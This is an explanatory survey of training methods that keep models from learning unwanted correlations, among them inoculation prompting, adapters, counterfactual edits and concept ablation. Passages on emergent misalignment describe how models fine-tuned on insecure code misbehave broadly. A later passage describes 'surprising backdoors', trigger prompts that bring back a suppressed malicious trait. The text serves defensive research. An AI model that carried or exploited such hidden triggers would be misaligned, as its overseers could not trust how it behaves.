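When the correlation has no exceptions and collecting more data is impractical, developers can use *inoculation prompting*, which means requesting the unwanted behaviour during training and leaving the request out afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions too. In another run, the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example without changing the answers. When tested without that sentence, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the added sentence was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

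The examples fitted both habits equally well in every run, so the added sentence must have determined which one the model learned. The separation was imperfect in GPT-4.1, where the sentence about Spanish also made the model learn capitals less well, but this did not happen in a smaller Qwen model.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the sentence makes the unwanted trait less surprising, which leaves less error for training to correct. For example, if a model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without the sentence and 0.95 with it, the loss on that word falls from 4.6 to 0.05. This looks like a useful form of Kamin's blocking effect, with the sentence in the role of the light. Because the sentence already predicts the Spanish, training puts little pressure on the model to learn a general habit of speaking it.

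Two of their experiments support this explanation. In one, a sentence that resembled a working inoculation prompt but did not mention the unwanted behaviour had no protective effect. In the other, they taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" speaks Spanish. Prompts that depended on such invented associations worked only after the model had learned them.

The method also reduces *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, also misbehaves on unrelated questions. The sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this for three training sets, one of which contained only odd tastes in art and music, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also cites reports of 75–90% reductions in the emergent misalignment caused by reinforcement learning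 on a production system.

However, the model may still have the trait but hide it. In training, the trait always appeared with the added sentence, so the model may have learned to show it whenever a prompt resembles that sentence. Riché and colleagues found that the trait could return after prompts that shared the sentence's structure or keywords, or even negated it, as in "You are not a malicious, evil assistant". They call these prompts surprising backdoors because their meaning gives the model no reason to show the trait.

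Inoculation prompting also only works if the model will show the trait when asked. A model trained to refuse hate speech will refuse the inoculation prompt, so the hate speech in its training data is still surprising and the model learns it.

### Adapters that carry the trait

Riché and colleagues replace the sentence with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that a trainer can attach to a model and later remove. They first train one adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They then attach it, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the real data, which shows the wanted and unwanted traits together. Since the first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. Before deployment, they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

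They compared this with inoculation prompting and three other methods in nine set-ups. The unwanted traits included flattery, hate speech and emergent misalignment. On average, the basic adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting did. In two further versions, the model also learns *gates* that weaken the first adapter on some inputs. These versions kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed less of the unwanted one. The confidence intervals were wide, so it is unclear how much better the adapters are than the best of the older methods.

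The adapters most clearly outperformed inoculation prompting on traits that a prompt couldn't bring out. In one experiment, all the training answers were in French, encoded with a cipher that the model could not use on request. With an inoculation adapter attached during training, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although it never saw an unencoded French word. Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher.

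The researchers also searched for unintended triggers in three set-ups where inoculation prompting creates them. They found none from the basic adapter. The gated versions added some, but these were much weaker than those from inoculation prompting. An automated search found no new triggers for the basic adapter or for one of the gated versions. The researchers describe this as weak evidence that there are few.

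The first adapter's training set provides the information that separates the two traits. A trainer can use this method with examples that show only the unwanted trait, even if no examples show only the wanted one. These examples don't need to resemble the real data, since adapters trained on unrelated text worked about as well as those trained on matched text.

In a control test, an adapter with random weights had almost no effect, but an adapter for an unrelated trait reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait. Riché and colleagues think the model may have tied both traits to the presence of the adapter. If so, that could also explain why the basic inoculation adapter somewhat weakens the wanted trait.

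### When the trainer knows the decisive feature

A trainer who knows what makes an answer right can edit each example until the answer changes. In 2020, Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton paid online workers to turn positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive, changing no more than necessary. Training on the originals and revisions together is called *counterfactual augmentation*.

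In the refund file, an editor would change "the screen arrived cracked" to "the screen arrived in perfect condition" and the decision to "refuse". The customer still paid by card, so the edited request is a conflict case. Editing every request this way makes card payments equally common among approvals and refusals. The method's main appeal is that it does the same for every other feature the editor leaves alone, including those nobody has thought of.

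Kaushik and his co-authors found that a classifier trained on the original reviews correctly classified about 79% of new original reviews but only 56% of revised ones. Training on both versions raised the figures to about 82% and 92%. The classifier also relied less on a film's genre, which had been correlated with the reviewer's verdict.

Later results were less encouraging, and Joshi and He explained part of the reason in a separate 2022 paper. Editors tend to make the same few kinds of change, so a model can learn those changes and neglect other decisive features. If every editor replaces "cracked" with "in perfect condition", the model may learn those words and still miss "there's a hairline running down the glass". Editors can also introduce new correlations, for example by making the revised requests shorter.

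The trainer can instead tell the model which feature to use. In the arithmetic task with two possible rules, putting the right sentence before each example did little, because the model could fit the answers without reading it. *Focus instruction tuning*, which Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Focus on This, Not That!*, gives the same input different target answers depending on the instruction. If the instruction is to use the decisive feature, or to ignore an incidental one, the target is the correct label y. If the instruction is to use the incidental feature, the target is y_s, the label associated with that feature's value. Training then minimises

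$$-\log p_\theta\big(y_{\text{focus}} \mid I,\, I_{\text{focus}},\, x\big),$$

where I is the ordinary task instruction, I_focus is the instruction about features and y_focus is whichever target applies. For a cracked kettle bought with cash, the model should answer "approve" after "go by damage" and "refuse" after "go by payment". It cannot fit both answers without using the instruction.

Lamb and colleagues tested this on three models with 7 to 13 billion weights. In one task, the decisive feature was the logical relation between two sentences and the incidental feature was their genre. The models accurately followed instructions to use or ignore a feature on the genres in their training data. On three new genres, they got over 80% of answers right when told to use the logical relation or ignore the genre. They did badly when told to use the new genres, as expected, because they had never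 learned which label went with each.

A harder test is whether the skill carries over to a new *feature*. The researchers used questions in which a stereotype suggests one answer and the text may support another. They trained the models with instructions about six kinds of social bias, then tested them on those six and three others. Accuracy was about the same on the new biases as on the trained ones. However, the new biases came from the same collection of questions, so the result doesn't show that the models could ignore sentence length or a stray tag on request. The models had more trouble on the HANS test, where the features overlap.

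This method takes more work than editing, because the trainer must label the incidental features as well as the correct answers. In the main experiments, the researchers also balanced the training data so that genre did not predict the label. But the user can later choose a different feature without retraining the model. The large Qwen model in the feature-strength study also responded well when a prompt named the intended feature, so models may need less of this training as they improve.

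### When the trainer knows neither

A model's errors can point to a shortcut that nobody has identified. A simple method that Evan Liu and co-authors published in 2021 trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. If the first model used a shortcut, many of those examples will be ones where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The trainer doesn't need to label the shortcut across the training set, though Liu and his co-authors did use such labels on a small separate set to choose the method's settings.

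*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) traces failures back to individual demonstrations. In one experiment, a robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally if nothing was on top and vertically if another book was. The two movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but each occurred more often with a different background colour. In tests against the white background, which was associated with horizontal pulls, the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book was on top, causing that book to fall.

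The method scores each demonstration ξ by its effect on the results of m test runs:

$$\Psi(\xi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R(\tau_i)\,A(\xi, \tau_i).$$

R is 1 if run τᵢ succeeded and −1 if it failed. A estimates how much more likely the robot's actions in that run would have been if the demonstration had counted for more in training. Calculating A uses the model's gradients and doesn't require retraining for each demonstration. If A is 0.3 in each of 14 failed runs and 0.1 in each of 11 successful ones, the score is (1.1 − 4.2)/25 ≈ −0.12. The demonstration therefore probably does more harm than good.

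Agia and colleagues removed the demonstrations with the worst scores, mostly horizontal pulls against a white background, and retrained the robot. Its success rate rose from 44% to 84%. With 25 test runs for each policy, the standard error of that difference is about 12 percentage points, so the improvement is real but its size is uncertain. A rival method, which looked for differences between failed and successful runs, identified the book on top as the cause of failure. The background had actually caused the failures, and the book was just present when they happened.

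The method needs test runs in which the shortcut fails, although nobody has to identify the background as the shortcut. The researchers had chosen a test that exposed this one. Removing demonstrations also can only rebalance the existing set. If every demonstration against white had been a horizontal pull, no subset would have included a vertical pull against white. On one simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the robot perform worse.

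### Testing a demonstration on other problems

Trainers can also screen worked solutions before putting them in a prompt. They often let a model write its own solutions and keep those that reach the right answer, but a bad method can reach it by luck. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, add a test. They have the model turn each solution into a short program, find three training problems with the same logical structure, and run the program on each, changing only its inputs. They keep the solution if the program gives the right answer often enough.

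The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school maths, harder maths problems with two added conditions, and questions that require calculation from a passage. The first two columns show the percentage of correct answers, and the third shows a score that gives partial credit.

| How the researchers chose the solutions | School maths | Harder maths | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 91.6 | 58.1 | 72.7 |
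| Right answer, with programs in the prompt | 84.9 | 62.1 | 79.2 |
| Program also works on similar problems | 91.7 | 65.3 | 80.5 |

The paper emphasises a 7-point gain on harder maths, but the second row is a fairer comparison because it uses the same format as the third. Compared with that row, the extra test added about 3 points on harder maths and 1 on passages. The tiny gain over the first row on school maths is within the variation between runs. With Llama 3 8B, the extra test added less than a point on harder maths.

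The test can also be too strict. When the researchers required five similar problems instead of three, Qwen's accuracy on harder maths fell by 9 points, probably because fewer and less varied solutions passed the test.

The test selects solutions that state a reusable method, which are useful as demonstrations whether or not the model used the method itself. Ye and colleagues go further and describe these solutions as faithful to how the model reached its answer. The test doesn't establish this, because a model could guess an answer and then write a valid method for it, and the program would still work on every similar problem. They also acknowledge that a shortcut shared by all the similar problems would pass.

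### Removing a concept during training

Helena Casademunt and co-authors introduced *concept ablation fine-tuning* in 2025 for cases where the trainer has no examples of the failure at all. They first collect the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Standard statistical tools then break these into directions, each of which may correspond to a concept. A person, or another language model, reads the texts in which each direction is strongest and marks the unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning, the method removes those directions from the activations. If u is an unwanted direction of length 1 and h is the vector of activations, the model continues with

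$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u.$$

This can work even when the correlation holds in every training example, as the small refund model from the discussion of gradient descent shows. Each update there changed a feature's weight in proportion to the feature's value, so setting payment to 0 during training means that its weight never moves. All the error remains for damage to correct, so the model learns the damage rule from a file that fits both rules equally well. When payment returns after training, its weight is still zero and it has no effect on the decision. The examples contain no more evidence for the damage rule than before, but the card rule is no longer available to the learner. (A pretrained model doesn't start from zero, so any link it had already learned between the concept and the answer could survive.)

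Casademunt and her co-authors tested this on two kinds of multiple-choice task in which an unintended cue always matched the right answer in the training data. In one, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun, which always matched the stereotype for the person's profession. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model failed when the correct pronoun went against the stereotype. Across both kinds of task, removing the unwanted concepts raised accuracy on such reversed tests from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. In models fine-tuned on insecure code, the method reduced emergent misalignment by factors of 18 and 6, and the models still learned to write the code.

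Concept ablation works only if the unwanted concept has directions of its own. The researchers could not separate a question about subject–verb agreement from one about pronouns, and the method failed on that pair. A model may also represent a concept in more directions than anyone has identified. Features that matter in combination with others, such as word overlap, are poor candidates for removal because the model needs them to find the right answer. In the nine set-ups that Riché and colleagues tested, concept ablation gave a worse average trade-off between wanted and unwanted traits than their adapters.
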